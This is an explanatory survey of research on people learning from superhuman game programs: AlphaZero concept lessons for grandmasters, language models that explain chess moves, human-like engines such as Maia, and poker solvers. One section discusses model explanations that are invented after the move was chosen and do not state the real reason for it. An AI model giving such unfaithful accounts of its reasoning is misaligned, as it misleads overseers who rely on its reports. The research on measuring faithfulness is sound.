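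Scoring answers against AlphaZero's move may also have penalised good alternatives. In the example of the bishop move to g5, AlphaZero's choice seems better than the grandmaster's for concrete reasons. Another strong engine could check whether this is also true in the other positions. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles but withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so outsiders can't regrade the test.

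It is also unclear how much of the material was new to these players. They described some of the ideas as "something new" and "hard to spot", which is better evidence of novelty than the filter could provide. But they were commenting on individual moves, and a surprising move can come from a familiar concept. AlphaZero's style was also publicly known by 2023. Schut and colleagues mention *Game Changer*, a 2019 book that analyses its recurring themes in detail, and earlier research into whether human players had been adopting those themes. Kramnik had studied AlphaZero's games closely as a co-author of the probing study.

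The study didn't retest the players later, so it can't show whether their improvement lasted. It also didn't measure changes in their tournament play, which would be very hard to detect after lessons on three or four concepts because a player may go many games without reaching a suitable position. Gukesh's later world title is therefore no evidence that the lessons worked. Giving the players new puzzles on the same concepts a few months later would have been a more practical test.

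### Criticism and follow-up

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess about the preprint, questions how much the players learned. It argues that people often recognize a concept in a position but reject the right move because they miss something later in the calculation. Weighing several ideas can also be harder than finding them. On this view, the grandmasters may have failed because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, not because they lacked its concepts.

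The post uses the bishop move to g5 as its example. It compares the queen sacrifice when Black's pawn is on h6 with the same sacrifice when the pawn is on h7, and finds that the pawn's position decides who is better. A player could understand how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens and still not foresee that. The post also gives a more ordinary reason for the bishop move. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange a knight, bring the other one to h5 and advance the f-pawn, with a good position. That advance is less effective once Black has a pawn on h6. A grandmaster could therefore have found AlphaZero's move without seeing the sacrifice.

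This is a strong objection to treating every missed puzzle as a missing concept. It doesn't explain the improvement as well, because a few hours with AlphaZero's lines would hardly make a world-class player better at calculating. Unless the rise came from chance or from a better sense of which answers the test rewarded, the players probably learned something about which moves to consider. That could count as a concept even if they still had to calculate each line. The players' written summaries could help settle this, since a player who considered the bishop move and rejected it after a miscalculation needs a different lesson from one who never thought of it. But the published excerpts cover only a few positions.

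As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with grandmasters. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the AlphaZero studies pioneering and notes that few researchers have tried to teach people using knowledge from superhuman chess programs. Lomasov and colleagues adapted the concept vectors to another network but did not test whether people could learn from them. They note that the original analysis covered only standard chess. Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions, would be a harder test for people too.

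AlphaZero is proprietary, and Schut and colleagues say they can't share its code or games. Repeating the study may not require either, because the puzzles are public. Another group could give the puzzles to strong players who haven't seen them, add a comparison group and check the answers with a different engine.

Schut and colleagues call their human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept. They say that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger study, and that players below these grandmasters' level may need something other than example positions to learn from. Because of their schedules, the grandmasters had a fixed amount of time to study AlphaZero's lines. The researchers would like to give players longer, which they suspect would lead to deeper insights.

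Their most specific proposal is to let players try their own moves during the lesson and see how AlphaZero responds. In the study, players saw the lines that the researchers had selected. A player whose idea was not among them could learn that AlphaZero chose something else without learning what was wrong with the idea. In an interactive version, the grandmaster who put the bishop on e3 could play the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn still on h7 and watch it fail.

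## Chess models that explain their strategy in words

Schut and colleagues showed moves to grandmasters without explaining them. In 2026 several groups tried to add written explanations. Chess engines find strong moves but produce no text. Language models (neural networks trained to predict text) write fluently about chess, but they play much worse than engines.

Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, measured how often such writing is wrong. They split chess commentary into single claims and checked those that a chess program can verify. Of the checkable claims made by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, 22.0% were false. Access to chess tools, including the engine Stockfish, cut this to 9.2%. But with or without the tools, the commentary covered only 44% of the ideas in expert annotations of the same moves. The tools supplied facts about the position without helping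 GPT-5.4 pick out the important ones.

### Connecting a language model to a chess network

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model directly to the internal activations of a chess network. Their system, QUEEN, combines SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model that had seen little chess, with a Leela Chess Zero network that plays at a near-superhuman level without tree search.

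Leela's network produces a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Cross-attention layers pass this information to the language model. At each point in the text, the language model computes a list of numbers called a query, and each square's activations supply two more lists, a key and a value. The better a square's key matches the query, the more of its value the layer adds to the language model's activations. So when QUEEN is about to name the pieces attacking d5, it can use activations from the squares where those pieces stand. QUEEN has 16 of these layers, which take activations from successive depths of Leela's network.

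At first, the researchers froze both networks and trained only the connections and some new vocabulary for squares and pieces. They used questions whose answers a program could generate and check. The first questions covered where the pieces stand and which moves are legal, and later ones covered the same things after up to eight further moves. QUEEN answered 96% of the hardest type correctly on new positions. A version that skipped this stage avoided a mistake on the first move in only 1.3% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the full version at the same point in training.

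The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, write example explanations for 15,000 positions to train QUEEN. They kept about 8,600 explanations whose recommended move was legal and not a serious mistake. After training on these, QUEEN wrote fluently but still recommended many weak or illegal moves.

The final stage uses the fact that looking one move ahead usually gives a better judgement of a position. In numbers, the rule is

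value of a position = the highest value of −(value for the opponent after each move).

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. Bhaskar and colleagues apply the same rule to text. QUEEN names three promising moves and explains the position that follows each one. A second language model merges the three texts into one explanation of the original position, under instructions not to add chess ideas. This second model has to recommend the move that leaves the opponent worst off. For example, if the opponent's evaluations after the three moves are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns, it has to recommend the first move. QUEEN then trains on the merged text, so it learns to write from the original position what it could previously work out only after looking one move ahead.

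Stockfish checks the results. If QUEEN recommends a mistake in one of the later positions, the procedure starts again from that position. The researchers also discard a merged explanation if its main line is worse than QUEEN's original line at the first move where they differ.

Seven rounds raised QUEEN's estimated Elo rating from 1782 to 2697, with one dip. The ratings use the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in blitz, so QUEEN is about as strong as a typical grandmaster, not superhuman. The final rating comes from 32 games against eight engines. Its standard error is roughly 80 points if no games were drawn, which makes the rise much too large to be chance.

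QUEEN's vocabulary also comes from people. Bhaskar and colleagues tried replacing the GPT-5.6 Sol examples with templates based on Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation rules and got about the same playing strength, but those rules describe human concepts too. They acknowledge that the repeated rounds can't teach QUEEN to describe patterns it has never seen described. If Leela's network contains an unnamed concept, QUEEN might use it to choose a move, but would have to explain the move in familiar terms.

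### Stronger on moves than on ideas

The researchers judged the explanations by measuring the strength of the recommended moves, checking the predicted continuations with Stockfish, and having GPT-5.6 Sol grade the prose from 1 to 5.

| Measure | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rating | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 |
| First move not a mistake, tactical puzzles | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
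| Whole line free of mistakes, tactical puzzles | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Soundness of the variations discussed | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Correct use of chess ideas | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

QUEEN produces the best moves but has the lowest score for ideas, which is a serious weakness in a teacher because a learner can already get strong moves from any engine. One published sample with this kind of error describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, though Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

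The grades are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own explanations alongside the others, and language models are unreliable judges of chess. Hebbar and colleagues tested an earlier automatic judge on 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false, and it gave 40% of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. QUEEN's judge received Stockfish's analysis, which should help it catch bad moves but is less useful for catching misused ideas. Bhaskar and colleagues report no ratings by chess players and no test of whether anyone learned from the explanations.

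### Describing a strategy well enough to follow it

Giving an explanation to a player and seeing whether they play better is a more direct way to judge it. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) did this with both language models and people in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*. Their task, which they call strategy verbalisation, is to turn an engine's strategy into a short text from which a player can recover the right moves. The text has to cover more than one move, because the right continuation depends on the opponent's reply.

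For each puzzle, Stockfish supplies the solver's best move at every turn and the opponent's three best replies. A language model receives this tree of moves and describes it in words. In some versions, the model receives a list of relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", either with the tree or instead of it. To test the description, a player tries to solve the puzzle using it. At each of the opponent's turns, the test tries up to three replies and continues with the one the player handles worst. This exposes descriptions that work only if the opponent plays the expected moves. The score is the estimated chance of winning from the final position.

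The researchers first ran 100 puzzles with two language models as players, OpenAI's o3 from 2025 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. In these results, o3 also wrote the descriptions.

| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Only the position | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| List of concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description based on concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description based on the moves | 0.813 | 0.580 |
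| The tree of moves itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Perfect play, for comparison | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Descriptions based only on concepts did much worse than those based on the moves. A player told only "fork" doesn't know which piece should do the forking, or what to play if the opponent avoids it. The concept-based descriptions did help gpt-oss-120b, but Cui and colleagues found that this was partly because o3 had added specific moves of its own. Some of these moves were wrong. In one position, o3 recommended capturing with the queen when Black's only legal capture was with the king.

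This is good evidence that concepts alone are poor instructions for solving one puzzle, but weaker evidence about their value for teaching. A text that listed every correct move would do very well on this test and might leave the reader no better at the next puzzle. A concept too vague to solve the first puzzle might still help with the second.

Both players did slightly better with the tree itself than with o3's basic description of it, so putting the tree into words also lost some information. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) calls this kind of loss "verbalization debt". It compares two versions of a system that differ only in whether a chess network's output reaches the language model as activations or as text. The text version did worse, and training did not improve its commentary. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the same problem explains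 why QUEEN plays worse than Leela's network. Unlike a language model, a human learner can't avoid part of the loss by connecting to the activations.

### When the explanation is not the reason

A faithful explanation states what determined the system's decision. Cui and colleagues use "faithful" differently, for a text that preserves the engine's moves. Such a text may not state what determined those moves.

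One puzzle shows the difference. White captures a black knight on d5 with the queen. If Black's queen takes back, White's knight jumps to c7, where it attacks the king and queen at once. Black must deal with the check, so White wins the queen back and has gained a knight overall. o3's description recommends the capture and explains the fork clearly. A student could learn a true and reusable idea from it: a queen sacrifice can work if it draws the enemy queen onto a square where a knight can fork it.

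Stockfish had already chosen the move before o3 wrote anything. It searched many continuations and compared their scores, while o3 saw only the winning move and the replies to it. Stockfish surely searched the fork too, so the lesson overlaps with the calculation, but it is o3's account of why the move is good and not a record of how Stockfish chose it. Part of the account can't be Stockfish's reason, because o3 says that the queen captures a pawn on d5. The puzzle comes from a 2003 children's book, whose author explains the same fork in one sentence, which is also a good lesson without being a report of what Stockfish computed.

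Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, deliberately produce explanations of this kind. They give a language model Stockfish's solution to a puzzle and tell it to write as though it were discovering the answer. A smaller model, C1, is trained on about 39,600 of these texts, then trained further with a reward only for the correct move. Its accuracy on 900 puzzles rose from almost zero to 48.1%, while the model that wrote the texts scored 40.8% without the solution. In a smaller trial, removing the pretence of discovery from the texts lowered accuracy from 20.1% to 16.3%. So an invented account of how someone might find a move can be useful teaching material, at least for a language model.

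However, the reward for the correct move doesn't check the reasoning. C1's score on the 100 hardest puzzles fell from 26 to 22 after the practice stage. A drop of four puzzles could easily be chance, but Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning for hard puzzles doesn't capture why the moves work. They did not test human learners.

C1 and QUEEN write their reasoning before they state a move, so the text might influence their own choices even where it misdescribes an engine's choices. Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN merely copies Leela's preferred move and adds a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This rules out copying as a general explanation, but QUEEN could still select its own move first and justify it afterwards. A more direct test would be to change the reasoning partway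 through and see whether the move changes.

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move it supports. The main test used 200 endgame puzzles and explanations by GPT-4.1-mini, an older and much weaker model. Parfenova removed explicit mentions of the move and asked other language models to guess it. On a subset of 50 puzzles, Llama 3.3 identified the move 68% of the time from the full explanation, 7% with the mentions removed, and 5% from the position alone, so most of the apparent information came from the explicit mentions of the move.

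The explanations could still influence a reader. When another model ranked all the legal moves, it placed the correct move in its top three 42% of the time, but only 26% of the time when it was also given a brief explanation from an unrelated puzzle. Plausible but irrelevant text can thus make a judgement worse, which would also matter for overseers. Chess vocabulary did not guarantee quality either. In rook endings, the move was correct 9% of the time when the explanation mentioned a typical theme, compared with 14% when it did not.

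These tests are indirect, as Parfenova acknowledges. A justification invented after the move was chosen could still identify it perfectly, and a faithful explanation could fail because the model reading it is bad at chess. GPT-4.1-mini proposed a legal move only about half the time, so the results are weak evidence about stronger systems such as QUEEN. They do show that fluency, agreement with the chosen move and correctness don't always occur together.

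### What people did with the words

In the human part of their study, Cui and colleagues gave 30 university students 30 puzzles. Each student solved ten without help, ten with the book's explanations and ten with o3's. The researchers rotated the puzzles between these conditions. Most of the students were casual players, and none of those who gave a rating was above 2000.

| Opponent's replies tested | No explanation | Book | o3 | Perfect play |
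|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Worst of up to three for the student | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |

The descriptions written by the language model o3 and the text from the book both helped the students. The students did slightly better with o3's descriptions when the opponent played the expected reply, and slightly better with the book's text when the test included other replies. With 30 students, differences this small could be due to chance. When o3 played the same puzzles, it did better with its own descriptions in both cases, so its results don't reliably show what helps people.

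The students could read the text while they played, and each text described the puzzle they were solving. The scores therefore show that people can follow a machine's description of a strategy, but not that the strategy transferred to them, because the students never had to solve new puzzles without the text.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* tested whether explanations helped online workers learn to solve chess puzzles involving forks and pins. Participants practised with informative explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", placebos, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or no explanations, and then solved new puzzles alone. After the researchers removed unfinished and careless attempts, 70 people remained. On a score that rewarded speed and accuracy, the informative group averaged 0.129, the placebo group 0.102 and the group without explanations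 0.110. Only the difference between the informative and placebo groups was statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how good they thought the explanations were, so asking learners whether an explanation helped would have missed the effect.

This is modest evidence that the content of an explanation can help people solve new puzzles unaided. But the researchers wrote those explanations themselves, about two of the most familiar ideas in chess. The same design could test whether people learn anything from QUEEN's explanations.

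## Chess engines trained to play like humans

A player can understand why a move is good and still be unable to find the moves that have to follow it. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, for example, requires accurate play afterwards. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) points out that players often copy an engine's move and then can't follow it up. It may be better for them to study a slightly worse move that leads to a position they can handle.

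In the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*, the computer scientist Ashton Anderson says that ordinary engines point out every move that falls short of machine-like precision, but can't identify which mistakes a player should work on. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) also concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people. To choose suitable lessons, a program needs to estimate which moves players at a given level are likely to find. Human-like engines can provide that estimate because they learn to predict the moves that people of a given strength make.

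### Nine networks for nine levels

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) presents Maia, the best-known human-like chess engine. Maia consists of nine separate networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Its design comes from AlphaZero, but its policy learns to predict the move the person played instead of the best move. Maia then chooses the most likely move without tree search. In early tests, adding a little search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

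The researchers tested the networks on about 500,000 new positions from each band, excluding openings, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Versions of Stockfish matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time, Leela Chess Zero at most 46%, and the Maia networks between 46% and 53%. All of these engines did far better than guessing, since an average position offers at least 20 legal moves.

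The results also show that weakening a strong engine doesn't make it play like a weak human. The usual way to weaken Stockfish is to limit how far it looks ahead. But every limited version predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players, and the strongest versions were generally the best at predicting even weak players' moves. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on.

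When a player makes an error as bad as leaving the queen to be captured for free, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time, according to Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess*. Weak players' mistakes therefore can't be purely random, because no network could predict random mistakes. The article suggests that the difference between one skill level and the next may even be "algorithmically teachable".

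### Maia-2 and its successors

Because the nine networks learned separately, one may predict the best move in a position, the next a blunder, and the one after that the best move again, though people rarely improve that way. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the nine networks with a single one that receives both players' ratings along with the position. Its attention layers combine the ratings with the position, so the same feature of a position can affect the prediction differently at different ratings.

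Maia-2 matched 53.25% of human moves, averaged over three groups of players, while the best of the original networks matched 51.39%. Consistency across ratings improved much more. Maia-2's probability for the best move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with only 1% for the original networks.

Later engines use more information about the game. Allie, which *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces, reads a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model reads text, and also predicts how long players think and when they resign. Maia-3, the engine in *Chessformer*, goes back to reading the board square by square, but includes the seven previous positions. *Chessformer* compares these engines on the same 884,049 positions from blitz games:

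| Engine | Year | Adjustable weights | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network closest to the player's rating) | 2020 | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 2024 | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The most recent engines also take the clock into account. *Otter* (2026) reports matching 55.23% of human moves, but compares this with Maia-2's published score instead of running both engines on the same positions. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two networks with Maia-3's design and gave only one of them the remaining time and the players' recent thinking times. The network with this timing data matched 56.19% of moves, and the other matched 55.46%. When players had less than 5% of their time left, the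 gap grew to 2.45 percentage points. Maia-3's own training left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

A network that accounts for the clock could help coaches distinguish mistakes caused by ignorance from those caused by haste. Players who were nearly out of time blundered in 11.6% of positions, and Dziwniel and Lu's network blundered in 11.4% of the same positions. When the researchers changed the clock input for these positions to show plenty of time, the network's rate fell to 9.0%. A coach might work on the mistakes that remain likely with more time and ignore those that become unlikely.

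No engine can predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy, because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes. That study adapts Maia-2 to individual players, and the project's website, Maia Chess, says that 20 games are enough for this. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the accuracy measure for ignoring the natural variability of human decisions. A teacher needs to know whether a learner would find a move 5% or 40% of the time, even if another move is more likely in both cases.

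### Finding a position that a learner is ready for

A human-like engine can estimate how likely players at the learner's level and at the level above are to find the best move. Identifying that move still requires a strong engine such as Stockfish. The most promising positions to teach are those where the two probabilities differ most.

Suppose a player rated 1500 makes three mistakes in a game. In the first position, the model predicts that players at 1500 have a 3% chance of finding the best move and players at 1600 have a 4% chance, so it is probably a move that only an engine would play. In the second, the chances are 92% and 94%, so the mistake was probably a slip. In the third, they are 35% and 60%. Players only slightly stronger usually find this move, so it is probably within the learner's reach. An ordinary engine, which sorts mistakes by how much they worsened the position, could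 easily put this third mistake last.

Such positions seem to be common. Tang, Jiao and colleagues counted the test positions in which Maia-2 predicts a wrong move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. These positions made up around 22% of the test set, compared with 17% for the original networks.

However, these models compare different people at different ratings rather than following the same people as they improve. Players at 1600 may find a move because they have seen the opening before or because they calculate better, and neither is a concept that a 1500-rated player could learn from the position. Someone also has to work out what concept a group of these positions has in common, which is the problem that Schut and colleagues' concept vectors were meant to solve for AlphaZero.

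### Search that stays close to human play

Predicting human moves is not enough to play as well as strong humans. Maia's 1900 network plays hundreds of rating points below the players it imitates, according to Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. A likely reason is that strong players look ahead and Maia doesn't. Jacob and colleagues therefore added search, but held it close to the human model. For the cooperative card game Hanabi, they state the rule as

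P(move) ∝ h(move) × exp(Q(move) / λ).

Here h is the probability that a human would choose the move, Q is the move's estimated value, and λ is a positive constant. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. The rule comes from a trade-off. Of all the possible sets of probabilities P, it gives the one that maximises

average value − λ × Σ P(move) × ln(P(move) / h(move)).

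The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when P equals h and grows as P and h become more different. So λ sets how large the penalty is for departing from human play.

Suppose that a chess position has three reasonable moves, and that Q is the expected score, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw:

| Move | Human probability | Value | Result at λ = 0.05 | Result at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
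| Natural move | 70% | 0.50 | 20% | under 0.1% |
| Good move that some players find | 25% | 0.60 | 52% | 3% |
| Best move, which few players find | 5% | 0.65 | 28% | 97% |

At λ = 0.05, the good move is worth 0.10 more than the natural one, so the rule multiplies its odds relative to the natural move by exp(0.10 / 0.05), or about 7.4, which makes it the most likely choice. The best move gains even more, but its human probability is too low for it to become the most likely. At λ = 0.01, the values outweigh the human probabilities, and the rule nearly always picks the move an ordinary engine would. At a very large λ, it would return the human probabilities. A teacher could use a middle setting to find a move that is better than the learner's usual choice but still familiar.

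Jacob and colleagues ran Maia's networks inside the kind of tree search AlphaZero uses. This search only approximates the rule and measures the distance from human play in the opposite direction, but it has a similar setting for how closely to follow the human model. At the best setting, the 1900 network's accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. At the loosest setting they tried, it fell to 52.4%, which helps explain why search had hurt Maia's predictions in the original study. At some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of games against the same network without it, and also predicted human moves better.

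Search helped even more when a network predicted the moves of players rated above the band it was trained on. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this restrained search changes a network's play in much the same way that people's play changes as they improve. If so, adding a little search to a network trained on 1500-rated players might indicate what those players will learn to see next. Jacob and colleagues did not test this with learners.

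### Playing so that a weaker partner can continue

Hamade and colleagues tried a more direct way to produce moves that weaker players can use. They teamed a strong engine (the senior) with a weak one (the junior), so that a brilliant move by the senior was worth little if the junior couldn't follow it up. The junior was Maia's 1100 network, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess.

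In the tag-team game, a fair coin flip before every move determines whether the senior or the junior plays it, and the two can't consult. Suppose an attacking move gives the team a 90% chance of winning if the senior plays the team's next move, but 40% if the junior does. A quiet move gives 70% either way. The averages are 65% and 70%, so the senior should play the quiet move, although the attacking move would be better if the senior were playing alone.

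The other game, hand and brain, is a variant popular with human players. The senior, as the brain, names a type of piece, and the junior, as the hand, chooses a move with a piece of that type. Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who says that as the brain he often picks a weaker option that suits his partner better.

The study tested three kinds of senior. The tree agent adds tree search to Maia, so it chooses moves as if both sides will play like Maia. The expector predicts the other players' moves using models of them. In the tag-team game, it averages its winning chances over the possible results of the next two coin tosses. The attuned agent is Leela trained further on 10,000 games played by mixed teams. Each senior's team played a team led by ordinary Leela, which is superhuman at about 3050 Elo. The table gives the share of points won, counting draws as half.

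| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three new seniors lost badly to Leela when playing alone but beat it when each side had a weak partner. Being weaker than Leela can't explain this, because Maia is weaker still and did very badly as a senior. An engine's strength is therefore at least partly separate from its usefulness to a weaker partner.

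But some of the advantage came from setting traps for the other team's junior. A version of the expector that aimed only to trick the opposing junior scored 62.5% in the tag-team game, while one that aimed only to help its own junior scored 57.0%. Only the second result is relevant to teaching, and it is still above 50%.

The seniors' success also depended on a good model of their partner. The expector designed for the 1100 network scored 66.5% with that network as its junior, but only 53.0% when Hamade and colleagues paired it with a 1900 network. An expector designed for the 1900 network scored 65.5%. With a weakened Stockfish as the junior, the expector designed for Maia lost, scoring 44%. The researchers also tried 23 networks that each imitated a particular Lichess player, while the expector had only the general Maia network closest to that player's rating. The median score was 53.3%.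 A general model of a learner's level may therefore be useful, but much less so than a model of the individual learner.

### No test of what people learn

These juniors were fixed networks that learned nothing from their seniors. Hamade and colleagues left tests with human partners to future work. A literature search found no trial in which people trained with a human-like engine and then took a test without it.

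Tang, Jiao and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on Lichess that measured how often people asked for a rematch. Players did so 41.2% of the time after playing Maia-2 and 40.3% after playing the original Maia. These rates give some indication of whether people enjoy playing the engine, but do not measure whether they improve. The researchers hoped that others would build learning aids with Maia-2, and said it could not replace skilled human coaches.

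*StudentSim* (2026) comes closer to teaching by training chess tutors with feedback from simulated students. Competitive players then rate the tutors' answers for accuracy, guidance and personalisation without knowing which tutor wrote them. These ratings may not show whether a student learns anything. In the experiment with forks and pins, learners' opinions of the explanations did not show which ones had helped.

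*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) had 60 non-experts play chess against Stockfish, an ordinary engine, on three consecutive days. Each session had three test games, three games with instruction and three more test games. This is the most suitable design available, and it could be reused to compare two ways of choosing lessons. One group would study the mistakes from their own games that slightly stronger players usually avoid, and the other would study the mistakes that most lowered Stockfish's evaluation of their position. Both groups would then solve new positions without help.

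### Only what people already do

One objection is that a model of human play contains only what humans already do, so it can't be used to teach concepts found only in superhuman engines.

A human-like engine could make it much easier to spread what human experts already know, without adding to it. For most learners this hardly matters, because what a slightly stronger player knows is new to them.

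Engines trained to imitate people can also play better than those people. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the players they learned from, because each player's mistakes average out. Allie learned only from human games, but with search it played at grandmaster strength against opponents rated around 2500. However, grandmaster strength is well below superhuman, and better play doesn't necessarily involve new concepts.

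A stronger reply is that the new knowledge can come from a superhuman engine, while the model of human play only selects what human players could grasp. For example, *Matilda* (2026) guides an engine's search with a policy based on Maia-3. In the rule from Hanabi, Q could come from AlphaZero and h from Maia.

But this selection works against the most novel ideas. Under that rule, an unusual move becomes more likely than a common one only if its value is higher by more than

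λ × ln(human probability of the common move / human probability of the unusual move).

DeepMind estimated that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 about one time in 10,000. At λ = 0.05, a move that rare would have to be worth 0.44 points more than the natural move in the example, which is nearly the difference between a draw and a win. Few moves are that much better than a sensible alternative. A smaller λ would admit move 37, but also many others that the learner couldn't follow up.

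The method is least useful for the best players. Maia-2 puts everyone rated above 2000 into one group, and Tang, Jiao and colleagues say the best players remain difficult to model. No human is stronger than the world champion, so even a perfect model of human play could not show the champion what a stronger human would do.

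## Poker solvers and the players who study them

Professional poker players have been learning from strong programs since about 2015. Noam Brown, who helped build two of these programs, says in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that all professionals now train with such programs. Poker therefore offers many more learners than the AlphaZero chess study, which had four, but hardly any controlled tests.

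Poker players who study solvers also have to learn to act at random, which chess doesn't require. Chess players can look for the best move because they see the whole board. In poker the cards are hidden, and a player who always acts the same way with the same cards soon gives them away. The best strategy is therefore often to choose among several actions with set probabilities.

In Texas hold'em, the most popular variant, each player receives two private cards. The players bet, then bet again each time the dealer reveals shared cards, first three (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and then a fifth (the river). A player facing a bet can call it by putting in the same amount, raise it, or fold and give up the pot.

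### Why good players bluff

The main idea appears in a much smaller game, one of several solved in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019). The pot starts with 1 chip. One player, the bettor, has either the best possible hand or the worst, with equal chance. The other, the caller, always has a middling hand. The bettor can bet 1 chip or check, which means betting nothing. If the bettor bets, the caller can call or fold. If nobody folds, the better hand wins.

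The caller can't see the bettor's hand but knows which hands the bettor may hold and how likely each one is. Players call this the bettor's range. The range starts as half best hands and half worst hands. A bet changes it because the bettor may bet one kind of hand more often than the other.

In the solution, the bettor always bets the best hand and bets the worst hand half the time. The caller calls half the time. Neither can gain by changing:

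- **The caller.** In four typical deals, the bettor has the best hand twice and bets both times, and has the worst hand twice and bets once. One bet in three is therefore a bluff. A call wins 2 chips (the pot and the bet) against a bluff and loses 1 otherwise, so it earns 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0 on average. Folding also earns 0.
- **The bettor with the worst hand.** A bluff wins the 1-chip pot half the time and loses 1 chip half the time, so it earns 0, the same as checking.
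- **The bettor with the best hand.** A bet wins 1 chip when the caller folds and 2 when the caller calls, or 1.5 on average. Checking wins only 1.

A mixed strategy chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The table shows the bettor's average winnings in chips, assuming the bettor always bets the best hand.

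| Bettor's use of the worst hand | Caller never calls | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bluffs half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The equilibrium guarantees the bettor 0.75 whatever the caller does. A bettor who never bluffs can do better against someone who calls too much, but earns only 0.50 once the caller learns to fold. At equilibrium, the bluffs themselves only break even, but they give the caller a reason to call, so the best hand wins more.

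### How a solver finds an equilibrium

Hold'em ranges can contain hundreds of hands, and the right action with each depends on what the player would do with all the others. A solver is a program that computes an approximate Nash equilibrium for a poker situation. A common method is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, used and explain:

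1. Give both players some strategy for every decision. A decision can depend only on what the player knows: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far.
2. At each decision, calculate what each action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy, and subtract what the player's current mix of actions earned. The difference is the regret for not having chosen that action.
3. Add this to a running total for the action.
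4. In the next round, choose among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.
5. Repeat many times, then average each player's strategies over all the rounds.

The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each decision by how often the cards and the opponent would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it. This lets the program improve each decision separately instead of comparing complete strategies, of which there are far too many.

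Suppose in the small game the bettor bluffs half the time, but the caller calls only a quarter of the time. A bluff then earns 0.5 chips on average, checking earns 0, and the bettor's current mix earns 0.25. The regret is +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking, so the bettor starts to bluff more. This makes calling profitable, so the caller calls more, and bluffing begins to lose money. The strategies may keep swinging, but their averages approach the equilibrium.

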